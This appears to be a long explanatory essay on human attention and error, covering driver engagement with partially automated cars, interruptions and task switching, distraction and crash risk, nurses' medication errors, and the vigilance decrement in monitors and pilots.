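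In *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (2020), IIHS combined this approach with active engagement. It asked for robust checks on the driver and better ways of regaining lost attention, as well as shared control and limits on where the system works. Casner and Hutchins favoured training drivers beforehand. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *New Paper Explores Why We Should Train Drivers Using Cars* (2019), they warned that crashes could still happen if drivers of partly automated cars weren't properly trained.

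Relying on attention checks assumes that:

- sensors can tell whether a person is attentive, even one who is facing the road but thinking about something else
- the car detects a lapse, and the driver responds to the warning, before a hazard arrives
- warnings still work on drivers who have heard them hundreds of times
- an attentive driver can recognise the machine's mistake and correct it in the time left
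- drivers don't find ways to fool the sensors, and the car can do something safe if they ignore it.

### Comfort, and who wants to steer

One objection to active engagement is that people buy automation to do less. Google's volunteers, who liked their easier commutes, would have gained little from a car that made them keep steering.

Mueller and her co-authors surveyed 1,260 owners of cars with partial automation. Depending on the make, 13–18% preferred to be involved in steering, while 66–76% preferred to let the system handle things. One reply is that carmakers can sell the safety benefits separately, since automatic emergency braking addresses many of the same motorway crashes without taking over the driving. Toyota argued that people enjoy driving and would enjoy it more with a guardian system to catch their mistakes, though this may be truer of a winding road than of a daily commute.

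The survey also contains some evidence that design affects what people are willing to do. Owners watched a video of their own make of car approaching a trailer that was swerving in and out of its lane. Among Ford owners, 44% said they would steer to one side of their lane if they let the system pass the trailer, as did 41% of Nissan owners, compared with 33% for both Tesla and General Motors. These are only stated intentions, and people who like steering may buy different cars. Most owners of all four makes believed that their system stayed on while they steered, so any effect of the design can't depend much on drivers understanding it.

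### A machine that can correct a person

A guardian also has to know when the driver is wrong, but it can leave most decisions to the driver. For example, it doesn't have to understand a policeman's gesture, because it can do nothing and let the driver respond. Supporters of full automation can fairly ask why a machine that can catch a driver's mistakes shouldn't just drive, but then it would have to make the decisions a guardian can leave alone.

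Software that shares control with a driver needs to be right when it intervenes. According to Digital Trends (2019), Toyota considered blended control much harder in a car than in a fighter jet, because a car must constantly perceive and react to pedestrians and other traffic. Swerving into the next lane prevents a crash only if that lane is empty. If a driver crosses a lane line to avoid a child the software has not detected, the software may classify the move as a mistake.

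Designers can reduce wrong interventions by making the machine wait longer, but then it can do less. De Winter and his co-authors give 0.8 seconds before impact as an example of when emergency braking might start. At 60 mph, the car is then about 70 feet from a stationary obstacle. Even with immediate hard braking, at 9 metres per second squared, the car would still hit the obstacle at about 40 mph. To prevent that crash by braking, the machine has to start earlier, when it is less clear that the driver won't act.

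A good guardian might also make drivers careless. Ships sailed faster after they got radar, and drivers in a simulator went faster with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front. Abbink replies that nobody presses the accelerator counting on emergency braking to save them. That is convincing for a system that brakes only at the last moment, but less so for Guardian, because Pratt promised that drivers on a slalom course would never clip a cone, whatever they did with the controls.

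### Choosing the passive mode

Even if requiring engagement works, drivers may avoid it. Tesla's and Nissan's systems required hands on the wheel, yet 81% of the Tesla owners and about two-thirds of the Nissan owners in the IIHS survey said they at least sometimes drove with both hands off. Carmakers have a commercial reason to allow this, since a rival can offer a car in which drivers have to do less.

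Mueller and her co-authors suggest making regular participation a condition of using the system. A driver who stopped helping to steer would lose the assistance, and the requirement would also remind people that the car can't drive itself. The assistance must be gentle enough that drivers don't feel they are fighting it, which some owners of existing systems already complain about. Straight motorways are a harder problem because they need only tiny movements of the wheel for long periods. Mueller and her co-authors don't know how to keep drivers sharing the steering when there is so little to do.

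## How much distraction and task switching raise error rates

Psychologists have measured how much distraction harms people's performance in laboratories, hospitals and cars. The effects they report range from a delay of a fraction of a second to a sixfold rise in the odds of a crash, and some of the best-known estimates are smaller when researchers compare similar cases.

### Why two tasks get in each other's way

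Two tasks interfere when they need the same eyes or hands. A spoken task can also interfere with a visual one, because people mostly choose one response at a time. A driver working out how to answer a hard question may be a little late in deciding to brake, even with both eyes on the road.

People therefore tend to alternate between demanding tasks, and each switch hurts their performance. Rogers and Monsell (1995), in *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks*, showed people pairs of characters such as "2F". In one task people judged whether the digit was odd or even, and in the other whether the letter was a vowel or a consonant. They switched tasks every second trial in five experiments and every fourth trial in a sixth. In Borchert's software version, the pairs move clockwise around a grid of four squares, and their position shows which task is due, so people can predict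 each switch.

People still performed worse just after a switch than when they repeated a task. This switch cost fell as Rogers and Monsell lengthened the pause before the next pair to 0.6 seconds, so people can partly prepare. But even with a pause of 1.2 seconds, a large switch cost remained on the first trial of the new task, though not on later trials. Rogers and Monsell concluded that people can't finish switching until they see an item for the new task. Other psychologists think people could prepare fully but sometimes fail to. The switch cost was also higher when the pair included a character from the other task, which suggests that seeing such a character brings that task back to mind.

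Being ready to switch tasks slows people down even when they don't switch. LaPlume (2022) describes a "mixing cost", in which people repeat a task more slowly when a second task might come up than when there is only one. This cost tends to be larger than the switch cost. A driver who supervises a car while staying ready to steer also has to keep two tasks prepared.

In simple laboratory tasks like these, both delays are usually fractions of a second. At 60 mph, a car travels about 18 feet farther if the driver acts 0.2 seconds later. That can matter in an emergency, but 0.2 seconds is much shorter than the five seconds the operator in Tempe spent looking down.

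### How a suspended goal fades

After an interruption, a person also has to remember what they were about to do. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, treat an intention like any other memory. It has a level of activation, meaning roughly how easily it comes to mind, which they calculate as

m = ln(n / √T)

Here *m* is the activation, *n* is the number of times the person has recalled the goal, and *T* is the goal's age in tenths of a second. In the model, a person can recall the goal once every tenth of a second.

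Suppose someone spends 1.5 seconds rehearsing the next step. Then *n* and *T* are both 15, and the step's activation is ln(15/√15), or about 1.35. If the phone rings and they don't think about the step again, *n* stays at 15 while *T* keeps growing. Seven seconds after they began rehearsing, *T* is 70 and the activation has dropped to about 0.58. It reaches zero at 22.5 seconds, after which they can't recall the step without a reminder. If they had rehearsed for only half a second, it would have reached zero at 2.5 seconds.

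Old goals also compete with the current one, because they linger in memory and a person retrieves whichever goal is most active at that moment. In Altmann and Trafton's main example, a new goal arises every seven seconds, and their equations give the strongest old goal an activation of about 0.7. A fresh goal with an activation of 1.35 will usually be retrieved ahead of it, but once the newer goal has faded to 0.58, the old one is more likely to be retrieved. The person then confidently resumes at the wrong step. Longer rehearsal doesn't solve the problem, because a heavily rehearsed goal interferes with later ones.

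It helps to have a cue, such as an object the person notices both before leaving the task and on coming back. Altmann and Trafton therefore thought the few seconds between a phone ringing and someone answering it were especially valuable, and suggested training operators to pick a cue in that time.

They tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs. The model implied that people should spend one to two seconds memorising each goal, which fits the 2.4 seconds participants took to form and store one. This is modest support because it comes from one puzzle. Later experiments used a similar puzzle to test interruptions directly. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found that people took longer to retrieve a goal after a longer interruption, and Hodgetts (2006) found that most of the loss came early, as the formula predicts. But Hodgetts and Jones also found that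 more complex interruptions did more harm. The formula has no term for complexity, so it can explain this only if more complex interruptions leave people fewer chances to rehearse the goal.

### Interruptions of three seconds

Two of the same researchers then tested how short an interruption can be and still cause errors. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick taught 300 undergraduates a seven-step routine based on the word UNRAVEL. Each screen showed a letter and a digit, and each step required a choice about one feature of the display. At U, for example, students reported whether a character was underlined or italic, at N whether the letter was near to or far from the start of the alphabet, and at R whether a character was red or yellow. After L they went back to U.

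Each answer belonged to only one step, so the researchers could tell a sequence error, in which someone did the wrong step, from a mistake made on the right step.

About every six steps, a box appeared and the student had to type characters into it. Two hundred students typed four characters, which took 4.4 seconds on average. The other hundred typed two, which took 2.8 seconds, about as long as an ordinary step. When the routine resumed, nothing on the screen showed where they had left off.

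Students made a sequence error on 5.8% of the steps right after the 4.4-second interruptions, compared with 1.8% of other steps. For the 2.8-second interruptions, the rates were 4.3% and 2.0%. The longer interruptions more than tripled the rate of sequence errors, adding about one error per 25 interruptions, and the shorter ones more than doubled it, adding about one per 43.

The interruptions made students lose their place but did not make them less attentive or careful in general. Those who resumed at the right step judged the colour or the letter as accurately as before. The effect on keeping their place was gone by the second step. Students took only about 0.3 seconds longer to resume after the longer interruptions, and no extra time after the shorter ones.

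When students lost their place, they usually landed close to it. After the longer interruptions they were more likely to repeat the step they had just done than to skip one, while in uninterrupted work they more often skipped. This fits the idea that neighbouring steps compete in memory. But fading memory alone can't explain why the shorter interruptions caused errors, because they lasted no longer than a normal step. Altmann and colleagues suggest that paying attention to one step also prepares the next, and that an interruption disrupts this.

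The size of the effect depends on the set-up. The researchers told students who scored above 90% to go faster, which probably raised their error rates. They also note that most earlier studies found the reverse pattern, in which interruptions slowed people down but caused no extra errors. Many of those studies used richer displays that let people work out where they had left off. Outside the laboratory, a ticked checklist can also show people their place.

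### Nurses giving medicines

Hospital nurses also follow a sequence of steps while other people interrupt them. In *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Woods and colleagues (2010) observed 98 nurses at two Sydney teaching hospitals as they gave 4,271 medications to 720 patients. A researcher followed each nurse and recorded every interruption and what the patient received. The team later compared what the patient received with the patient's chart. They counted clinical errors, such as a wrong dose, separately from procedural failures, such as not checking the patient's identity.

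Nurses' procedural failures rose by 12.1% and their clinical errors by 12.7% with each interruption. The estimated risk of a major error was 2.3% without interruptions and 4.7% with four. More experienced nurses made no fewer clinical errors and had more procedural failures.

Even without interruptions, nurses made at least one clinical error in 25.3% of administrations. If one interruption raises that rate by 12.7%, to about 28.5%, a hospital that stopped every interruption would still have most of its errors. The research team's summary in Safety and Health Informatics in Practice (2011) describes interruptions as "only one contributor to errors".

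The link looks weaker still in the raw counts. Subtracting the uninterrupted administrations from the totals leaves 2,266 with at least one interruption, and 24.7% of those had a clinical error, slightly below the rate for uninterrupted administrations. The rate was 38.9% with three interruptions, but only about 175 administrations had that many. The 12.7% figure therefore depends heavily on the cases with several interruptions and on the team's statistical model. Procedural failures did differ clearly in the raw counts, occurring in 78.6% of administrations with interruptions and 69.6% of those without.

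An observational study also can't establish that the interruptions caused the errors. A very sick patient may need complicated drugs and also attract more visitors and doctors. A slow, difficult administration leaves more time for interruptions and has more steps to get wrong. Westbrook and colleagues found that the link didn't depend on the characteristics of the nurse or the hospital, but differences between patients could still contribute to it.

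*Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* describes an experiment in a simulated chemotherapy clinic, where significantly more nurses made errors with interruptions than without. Sixteen of 18 interrupted nurses made an error when verifying the volume of drug in a syringe. After the researchers worked with staff on ways to protect these tasks, 11 of 19 interrupted nurses made the same error with the changes in place. Interruptions can therefore cause errors, at least in a simulation with tasks chosen because they are vulnerable. These tasks are also unusually close to monitoring, because the nurses were checking something.

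### Trials of the "do not interrupt" vest

If interruptions cause many errors on real wards, preventing them should reduce errors. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care reviewed attempts to do this in *Evidence Briefings on Interventions* (2021). In that review, 11 studies found fewer interruptions and five found fewer medication errors. Only two of those five were randomised, and one of the two found no significant difference in interruptions or errors.

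In *Effectiveness of a ‘Do not interrupt’ bundled intervention to reduce interruptions*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues describe a randomised trial on eight wards of an Adelaide hospital. Nurses on four wards wore a vest when giving medicines, and the hospital asked staff and patients not to interrupt them. On those wards, interruptions unrelated to the medication fell from 50 to 34 per 100 administrations, or by about 15 relative to the other wards. Nurses found the vests hot and cumbersome, and only 48% would have supported making them hospital policy.

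That trial did not measure errors, but a larger French one did. Berdot, Vilfaillot and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a ‘do not interrupt’ vest intervention to reduce medication errors*, randomised units in four hospitals and analysed 29 units. Nurses made errors in 7.09% of doses on the units with vests and 6.23% on the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Nurses were interrupted during 15.0% of doses with vests and 20.8% without, but the researchers concluded that the vests had no effect on interruptions either. Contrary to the Sydney study, they also found no link between interruptions and errors.

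The French result is good evidence against the vest but much weaker evidence about the effect of interruptions. The researchers planned the trial to detect a 45% fall in errors. If the Sydney figure is right and each interruption raises errors by 12.7%, removing 15 interruptions per 100 administrations, as in Adelaide, would lower errors by only about 2%, which no trial of this size could detect. If that figure is right, hospitals also can't expect much from a modest cut in interruptions.

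### Texting and the odds of a crash

For drivers, the best evidence comes from cameras in volunteers' own cars. An American study recorded more than 3,500 drivers this way between 2010 and 2013, and Thomas Dingus and colleagues at Virginia Tech used the recordings to analyse 905 crashes that caused injury or property damage. Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* reports that drivers were doing something distracting more than half the time they were driving.

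Researchers usually express the danger as an odds ratio, which is the odds of distraction in crashes divided by the odds in ordinary driving. *Adjusted Crash Odds Ratio Estimates of Driver Behavior Errors*, a re-analysis by Young, a driving-safety consultant, provides an example. Drivers were doing something besides driving in 618 of 905 crashes and not in the other 287, so the odds of distraction were 618/287, or 2.15. They were distracted in 10,247 samples of ordinary driving and not in 9,485, so the odds were 1.08. Dividing 2.15 by 1.08 gives an odds ratio of about 2. Because crashes are rare, this means that distracted drivers were roughly twice as likely to crash.

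Drivers were distracted in 68% of the crashes and in 52% of the samples of ordinary driving, an odds ratio of 2. Distraction therefore accounts for at most about a third of the crashes, and for that many only if the whole association is causal.

The estimates for texting are further apart. Likelier's *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data*, a page of excerpts from the Dingus paper, gives an odds ratio of 6.1. *Crash Risk of Cell Phone Use While Driving* (Owens, Dingus and colleagues, 2018), a second analysis of the same recordings published by the research charity AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, gives 2.22.

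| | Dingus and colleagues | Owens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 905 | 566 |
| Compared with | Alert, attentive and sober driving across the whole sample | Up to four moments of the same driver's ordinary driving in similar conditions |
| Odds ratio for texting | 6.1 | 2.22 (95% interval 1.07 to 4.63) |
| Odds ratio for talking on a hand-held phone | 2.2 | 1.16 (95% interval 0.50 to 2.70) |

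Owens and colleagues used a case-crossover design, comparing the six seconds before each crash with moments from the previous three months when the same person was driving at a similar speed, time of day and place, in similar weather and light. People who text at the wheel may also speed or follow too closely, so comparing them with careful drivers attributes some of the risk from their other habits to the phone. Comparing drivers with themselves removes that problem, and Owens and colleagues think this probably explains why their estimates are lower. Young also argues that unmatched comparisons inflate the risk, and when he used matched samples in an older study, the odds ratio fell for every distracting activity.

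The results also depend on what counts as a crash. IIHS's *Large naturalistic study provides new window on driver distraction* (2015) used the same recordings and found that 42% of the crashes were only a tyre touching or mounting a kerb. When IIHS excluded these, the odds of a crash were about five times as high when drivers were handling a phone, but IIHS had not adjusted for differences between drivers or conditions.

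The lower figure better estimates how much texting raises a particular driver's risk, though its interval runs from almost no effect to more than a fourfold rise. The danger also depends on the type of crash. For rear-end crashes, Owens and colleagues found an odds ratio of 7.77 for handling a phone in any way, with a very wide interval of 1.65 to 36.56. A large effect is plausible for these crashes because a driver who looks down can't see the car ahead slow.

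### Hands-free conversation

The evidence on hands-free calls is much less settled. Owens and colleagues saw too few of them, in crashes or ordinary driving, to estimate the risk. A widely repeated claim is that phone use multiplies crash risk by four, whether or not the phone is hands-free. *A Review of Data Analytic Applications in Road Traffic Safety. Part 1* attributes this figure to the World Health Organization. Young argued in an earlier paper that the true multiple for conversation is close to one.

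Part of the evidence that distraction is dangerous comes from drivers who look at a hazard and fail to see it. The National Safety Council's *Cognitive Distraction White Paper* describes a driver who passed stopped traffic, entered an intersection at 48 mph, and hit another vehicle without braking. The crash killed a 12-year-old boy. Witnesses had seen the driver looking straight ahead while she talked on her phone. A single crash can't show how common such lapses are.

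Camera studies are poorly suited to settling whether talking on a phone makes driving more dangerous. David Strayer, a University of Utah scientist who studies distraction, told the Los Angeles Times' *Texting, dialing while driving raise crash risk, study confirms* (2014) that video shows wandering eyes but can't measure cognitive distraction. He was discussing an earlier camera study that found no added danger from merely talking on a phone. Researchers may count a driver whose mind is wandering as undistracted, which makes the phone user look safer by comparison. But laboratory tests may exaggerate the danger, because drivers on real roads can save a call for an easy stretch or stop talking when traffic gets heavy.

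People may also replace one distraction with another. IIHS reports that laws against phone use and texting reduced phone use but not crashes. Its researchers suggested that drivers may have switched to hands-free calls or found other distractions.

### Error rates in safety handbooks

Engineers who assess nuclear plants can't run an experiment for every valve and switch, so they look up a human error probability, the chance that a person gets a given task wrong. The classic source is Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, issued as a draft in 1980 and completed in 1983. The final version gives the chance of missing an item in a long written procedure as 0.003 if the operator ticks off each step and 0.01 if the procedure has no place for ticks.

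Error rates are much higher for someone checking another person's work. In a routine check, the checker has a 0.1 chance of missing an error with a written list and a 0.2 chance without one. If the check requires the person to do something, such as take a special measurement, the chance drops to 0.01. This is a tenfold improvement over the routine check with a list, which is what supporters of active engagement would hope for.

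But these numbers are estimates rather than measurements, and the tenfold improvement is best read as what two experienced specialists believed. Swain and Guttmann had few records of errors from nuclear plants, so they adapted data from similar tasks elsewhere and relied heavily on their own judgement. They gave the 0.1 for routine checking an uncertainty factor of five in each direction, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.5.

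The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, later had researchers compare estimates from a simplified version of the method with operators' results in simulator exams. Operators had failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks, or 1.1%. The researchers warned against applying the result to real accidents because they had not studied how well the exams reflect them. A newer NRC collection adds data from plant operations, simulators and published experiments but still includes expert judgement.

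### Doing a task and watching one

Most of these people were doing a task themselves. The students lost their place in a routine, the nurses were giving drugs, and the drivers were steering. Someone who monitors an automated car has no sequence of steps to lose their place in, so the doubling and tripling of sequence errors doesn't directly apply to them. It applies better to someone who has to take over partway through a procedure and work out which steps the machine has finished.

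Distraction harms a monitor mainly by drawing their attention away when something fails. The Tempe operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, so if a failure was equally likely at any moment, it had almost a one-in-three chance of beginning while her eyes were off the road. She could still have caught some of those failures by looking up in time. The UNRAVEL students judged what was in front of them as well as ever once they were back on the right step, but good judgment doesn't help a monitor who looks back after the car has hit someone.

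People who do a task can also arrange their distractions around it. Drivers can wait for a red light before reading a message, and nurses can finish measuring a dose before answering a colleague. Someone monitoring automation can do this only if problems come with some warning. The people in the crash studies were also mostly driving the car themselves, and drivers may use their phones more when the car steers.

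The checker in the nuclear handbook is the closest match to a person monitoring automation. A checker who misses one error in ten catches 90%, the same share that the monitor in the invented example near the start caught before relaxing. But the checker knows when there is something to check and can take time to examine finished work, whereas a monitor may wait for hours and then have two seconds to respond.

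## Whether people can keep watching when little happens

Someone who watches an automated system for hours, waiting for a failure, is in much the same position as the radar operators whom the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying in 1943. The operators hunted German submarines from British aircraft, and Mackworth wanted to find out why they kept missing signals that were on their screens. Psychologists have repeated his main result many times since, but they still disagree about its cause.

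### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth designed a test that copied the radar operators' job without the radar. The observer watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small jumps, about one a second, and had to press a button whenever it made a double jump. Double jumps came at irregular intervals, about 12 in each half hour, or around one jump in 150. The watch lasted two hours.

Detections fell by about ten percentage points in the first half hour. They kept falling over the remaining 90 minutes, but much more slowly, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025). Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and also use the term when people still detect the signals but respond more slowly.

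The share of signals people catch at the start differs between experiments. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review by psychologists at Dalhousie University, reproduces curves from three laboratories that used about 30 signals an hour. In one, observers caught about 85% of signals at the start and about 75% by the end. In the other two, they began at around 70% and ended just above 50%.

Bainbridge took her half-hour limit from Mackworth's work. Even the worst of these groups still caught half the signals, so the limit is too strong if it means that monitors are useless after half an hour. It is fair when a missed signal could kill someone.

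Mackworth also found that a telephone call in the middle of the watch, a half-hour break, or telling observers how they were doing could reduce or remove the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that companies have a weak safeguard if they rely mainly on telling people to pay attention.

### Seeing less or reporting less

A hit rate can fall because people see less well, or because they become more reluctant to press the button when they are unsure whether the pointer made a double jump. To separate these explanations, researchers also need to know how often people report signals that never happened.

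Each event has one of four outcomes. If there was a signal, the observer either reports it (a hit) or doesn't (a miss). If there was no signal, the observer either reports one (a false alarm) or correctly reports nothing. Signal detection theory assumes that every event leaves an impression of some strength, that signals leave stronger impressions on average, and that the two ranges of strength overlap. The observer reports a signal whenever the impression passes a threshold.

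Two numbers then describe performance. Sensitivity, written d′, is how far apart the two ranges are. The criterion, c, is where the observer puts the threshold, with higher values meaning more caution. With *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false alarm rate,

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(2.3%) is about −2. An observer with 84% hits and 2.3% false alarms therefore has a d′ of 1 − (−2) = 3 and a c of −½ (1 − 2) = 0.5.

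Suppose that an hour later the hit rate has dropped to 69%. These invented figures show three ways it could have happened:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 2.3% | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Later, if the observer is more cautious | 69% | 0.6% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Later, if the observer sees less well | 69% | 6.7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Later, if the observer isn't watching 18% of the time | 69% | 1.9% | 2.6 | 0.8 |

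The theory handles the last row poorly. Someone who looks away or daydreams reports nothing during that time, so hits and false alarms fall in the same proportion. By the formulas, the observer then seems less perceptive and more cautious, even though they performed just as well as before whenever they were watching.

Researchers who first applied signal detection theory to monitoring disagreed about whether people miss more signals over time because they lose sensitivity or because they become more cautious about reporting them. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that their observers only became more cautious, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that theirs lost sensitivity. In 1979 Parasuraman proposed as a compromise that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a remembered standard, as when they listened for a tone slightly louder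 than usual. But a 1995 analysis of 42 studies found that sensitivity also fell in many other kinds of task.

Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that many of these losses of sensitivity might be illusory. If people raise hardly any false alarms to begin with, that rate can barely fall, so growing caution lowers only their hits and their calculated sensitivity drops. To test this, the researchers asked people to pick out the names of four-legged animals and included some names of other animals, which drew more false alarms. When the analysis was limited to the targets and these similar names, it showed that people had become more cautious but no less sensitive. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the earlier research, and *The vigilance decrement* supports the critics on that point.

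The most consistent finding is that people grow more cautious about responding the longer they watch. Several recent studies that estimated lapses of attention separately found that these also became more frequent over time, and one large dataset that had seemed to show falling sensitivity showed lapses instead. The difference between caution and lapses matters in a car because a camera can detect a driver who has looked away, but not one who sees something odd ahead and waits a little longer than before to see whether the car will handle it.

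Some of the caution may be sensible. Craig re-analysed 30 studies and concluded that people start out expecting too many signals and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. This decline is closely related to the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

### Four explanations for the decline

The oldest explanation still in wide use is that watching is hard work and uses up some limited mental resource faster than it recovers. If so, performance should decline faster on harder tasks, and rest should help more than a change of task. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, tested the second prediction on 266 students, who pressed a key when an oval appeared 25 mm from the centre of the screen but not when it appeared 20 mm away. Partway through, some rested for about 1.8 minutes, some switched to looking for a rare letter, and the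 others carried on. Only those who rested were better afterwards at telling the two positions apart. The other two groups got worse by about the same amount, although those who had carried on slowed down more.

This supports the idea that rest restores something, but the test took under five minutes, so it may not tell us much about a three-hour drive. Researchers also have not agreed on what the resource is. Some studies found that low blood sugar made no difference to sustained attention, though blood sugar is an obvious candidate. Performance can also drop very quickly and recover after a brief break, which is odd if the resource drains gradually.

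The opposite explanation, underload, is that people have too little to do, get bored and start thinking about something else. It predicts that their minds will wander more as the watch goes on, and that more engaging work will help. *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (2025) describes a test of the first prediction. For ten minutes, 310 American undergraduates pressed the space bar for every digit on a screen except 3. The researchers stopped them 15 times to have them rate their attention from 1 (completely on the task) to 5 (completely off it).

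A measure of accuracy fell by about 7% from the first third of the test to the last, while the mind-wandering rating rose by 26%. Students whose mind-wandering increased more also tended to lose more accuracy, but the correlation of −0.48 leaves about three quarters of the variation in accuracy loss unexplained. The average rating rose only from about 1.4 to 1.8, so most students said they were mostly on task throughout. The correlation also doesn't show which came first, since people who notice they are doing badly may give up and let their minds wander. The test is nearly the opposite of monitoring, because students pressed a key almost constantly and only rarely had to stop themselves.

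The underload account does not easily explain results from tasks that aren't dull. Several experiments found that performance declined more steeply when the task was harder, as the depletion account predicts. Others found that variety or extra steps improved performance, as underload predicts. People may watch best at a middling level of demand, which would reconcile these findings. One experiment found this pattern, but a later one did not.

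Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed in 2015 that executive control, the ability to keep attention where one wants it, declines during a task. In their account, the mind wanders by default, and mental resources stay constant but shift towards private thoughts as control weakens. A dull task can therefore be tiring, because it takes effort to hold one's attention on it. If they are right, wandering thoughts and missed signals should increase together, as they did among the undergraduates. However, they don't explain clearly why control should weaken, and researchers have tested their account less than the older ones.

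According to a fourth group of theories, people keep weighing the value of watching against the value of doing or thinking about something else, though they aren't necessarily aware of it. After an hour with no signals, watching seems less worthwhile. These theories predict that people will watch better when they have more to gain from it. In the undergraduate study, those who said they were more motivated did report a smaller rise in mind wandering, but their accuracy fell just as much as everyone else's. In another experiment, a reward improved performance only for a short time, which is hard to reconcile with the theory if the reward was still worth having.

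Neither 2025 review settles on a single explanation. *The vigilance decrement* argues that one is unlikely ever to emerge, because several causes probably operate at once. The explanations still suggest different remedies for people designing monitoring jobs. Depletion calls for shorter shifts and proper breaks, and underload for giving people more to do, which is close to active engagement. If people are allocating effort, the designer has to make watching worth the effort, which is hard to do honestly when the machine hardly ever fails.

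### Forty minutes in a simulated car

*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) tested whether the decline also appears in automated driving. Participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched the road for hazards. The share of hazards they detected dropped steeply during the drive, and their responses slowed. They also rated the job as demanding and stressful, which suggests that the problem isn't simply that monitoring is too easy.

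In a follow-up, 60 licensed drivers monitored a car that drove itself. They knew the automation could not detect vehicles that had stopped at intersections and were sticking out into their lane, so they had to watch for these hazards and tell them from vehicles that had stopped safely. The researchers varied the difficulty by changing how many places a hazard could appear in and how often there was a stopped vehicle to judge. Drivers detected hazards less well in the more demanding versions, and their performance declined over time.

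According to Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), accuracy fell by 7 to 21% over the 40 minutes. Even in the first ten minutes, drivers caught at best about 88% of hazards. Greenlee told radio station KTTZ that the drop ranged from 10 to 40% across the team's studies, depending on how hard the task was.

The initial 88% detection rate may matter as much as the decline. Drivers missed about one hazard in eight even when they were fresh, knew exactly what to look for and had nothing else to do, so a break every half hour wouldn't prevent those misses.

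A simulator can make drivers seem more or less attentive than they would be on a road. Drivers may try less hard because nobody can get hurt. But the hazards were also far more frequent than failures of a good automated car, and the experimenters had told drivers to expect them. Evidence from real cars is mixed. In one study, drivers' responses to a detection task slowed more over time with partial automation on than when they drove themselves. In another, drivers using Tesla's Autopilot on a motorway had a low workload that fell further during the drive, unlike the strain that Greenlee and colleagues' participants reported.

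### Pilots who watch other pilots

Airlines made monitoring a formal job after a crash in 1972, when an Eastern Air Lines crew became absorbed in a burned-out indicator light and didn't notice their plane descending into the Everglades. One pilot now flies while the other watches and calls out certain altitudes as the plane approaches or leaves them. For *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) put 16 airline pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator and recorded whether they made the required calls. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked what they were thinking about.

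The pilots missed 35 of 142 calls, or 25%, and only one pilot made all nine calls. Their performance did not decline significantly over time. The flight segments were short, averaging 16.5 minutes, but laboratory observers often show most of their decline within 15 minutes.

Casner and Schooler think the pilots avoided a decline because they rarely watched for long without interruption. They answered the radio, talked to the other pilot and adjusted equipment. These interruptions also caused them to miss calls. Pilots made 82% of the calls that came due while they were only monitoring, and 42% of those that came due while they were busy with something else. The gap is large, though only 26 calls came due while a pilot was busy.

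When they had nothing else to do, the pilots reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight 43% of the time. This did less harm than it might have, because they often timed it for when no call was pending. On the approach to the airport, where air traffic control left gaps between instructions, 84% of their stray thoughts came at such times. The earlier descent had few of these gaps, but their minds still wandered, and they made 68% of the calls due before a report of off-task thinking, compared with 91% of those due before a report of on-task thinking.

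The most useful comparison for the dispute over engagement is between the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring when the highest level of automation is switched on. Both were mostly watching the same machine, and they spent similar amounts of time talking or handling equipment. But the same people reported stray thoughts 21% of the time as the pilot flying and 41% as the pilot monitoring. Being responsible for the flying seems to have kept their minds on it, even though the autopilot was doing most of the work. The feeling of control that Toyota promises drivers with Guardian may therefore help keep them attentive, as well as help market the system.

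A pilot who forgets to make an altitude call may still know the altitude, and missing a call is not the same as missing an emergency. The experimenters had also told the other pilot in the cockpit not to volunteer help. The 25% figure is therefore better evidence of how often attention slips than of how often real crews let something dangerous through. Casner and Schooler note that work relying on human monitors has a good safety record, even though lapses seem to be common.

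### Is perfect attention impossible?

Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argue that perfect vigilance, meaning complete and uninterrupted awareness of one's surroundings, is impossible for people even in theory. They cite evidence that the brain processes what it senses in pulses, so attention strengthens and weakens several times a second. They add that brain networks active during mind-wandering also help with memory and creative thought, so switching them off permanently would be harmful. People must also refresh their goals from time to time or forget what they were doing, and brief sleep-like lapses increase as a task goes on.

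Sharpe and Tyndall consider three apparent exceptions: elite soldiers can stay vigilant for longer than most people, experienced Buddhist monks can keep their minds from wandering for long periods, and the drug modafinil reduces the decline in vigilance. They argue that all three involve managing attention better, and that even elite performers fluctuate when researchers look closely.

That reply works only because it requires monitors to be perfect. Any lapse, however short, counts as support for the argument, so a monitor who caught 9,999 of 10,000 failures would support it as much as one who caught half. Safety engineers don't need a perfect monitor, and brakes and sensors aren't perfect either.

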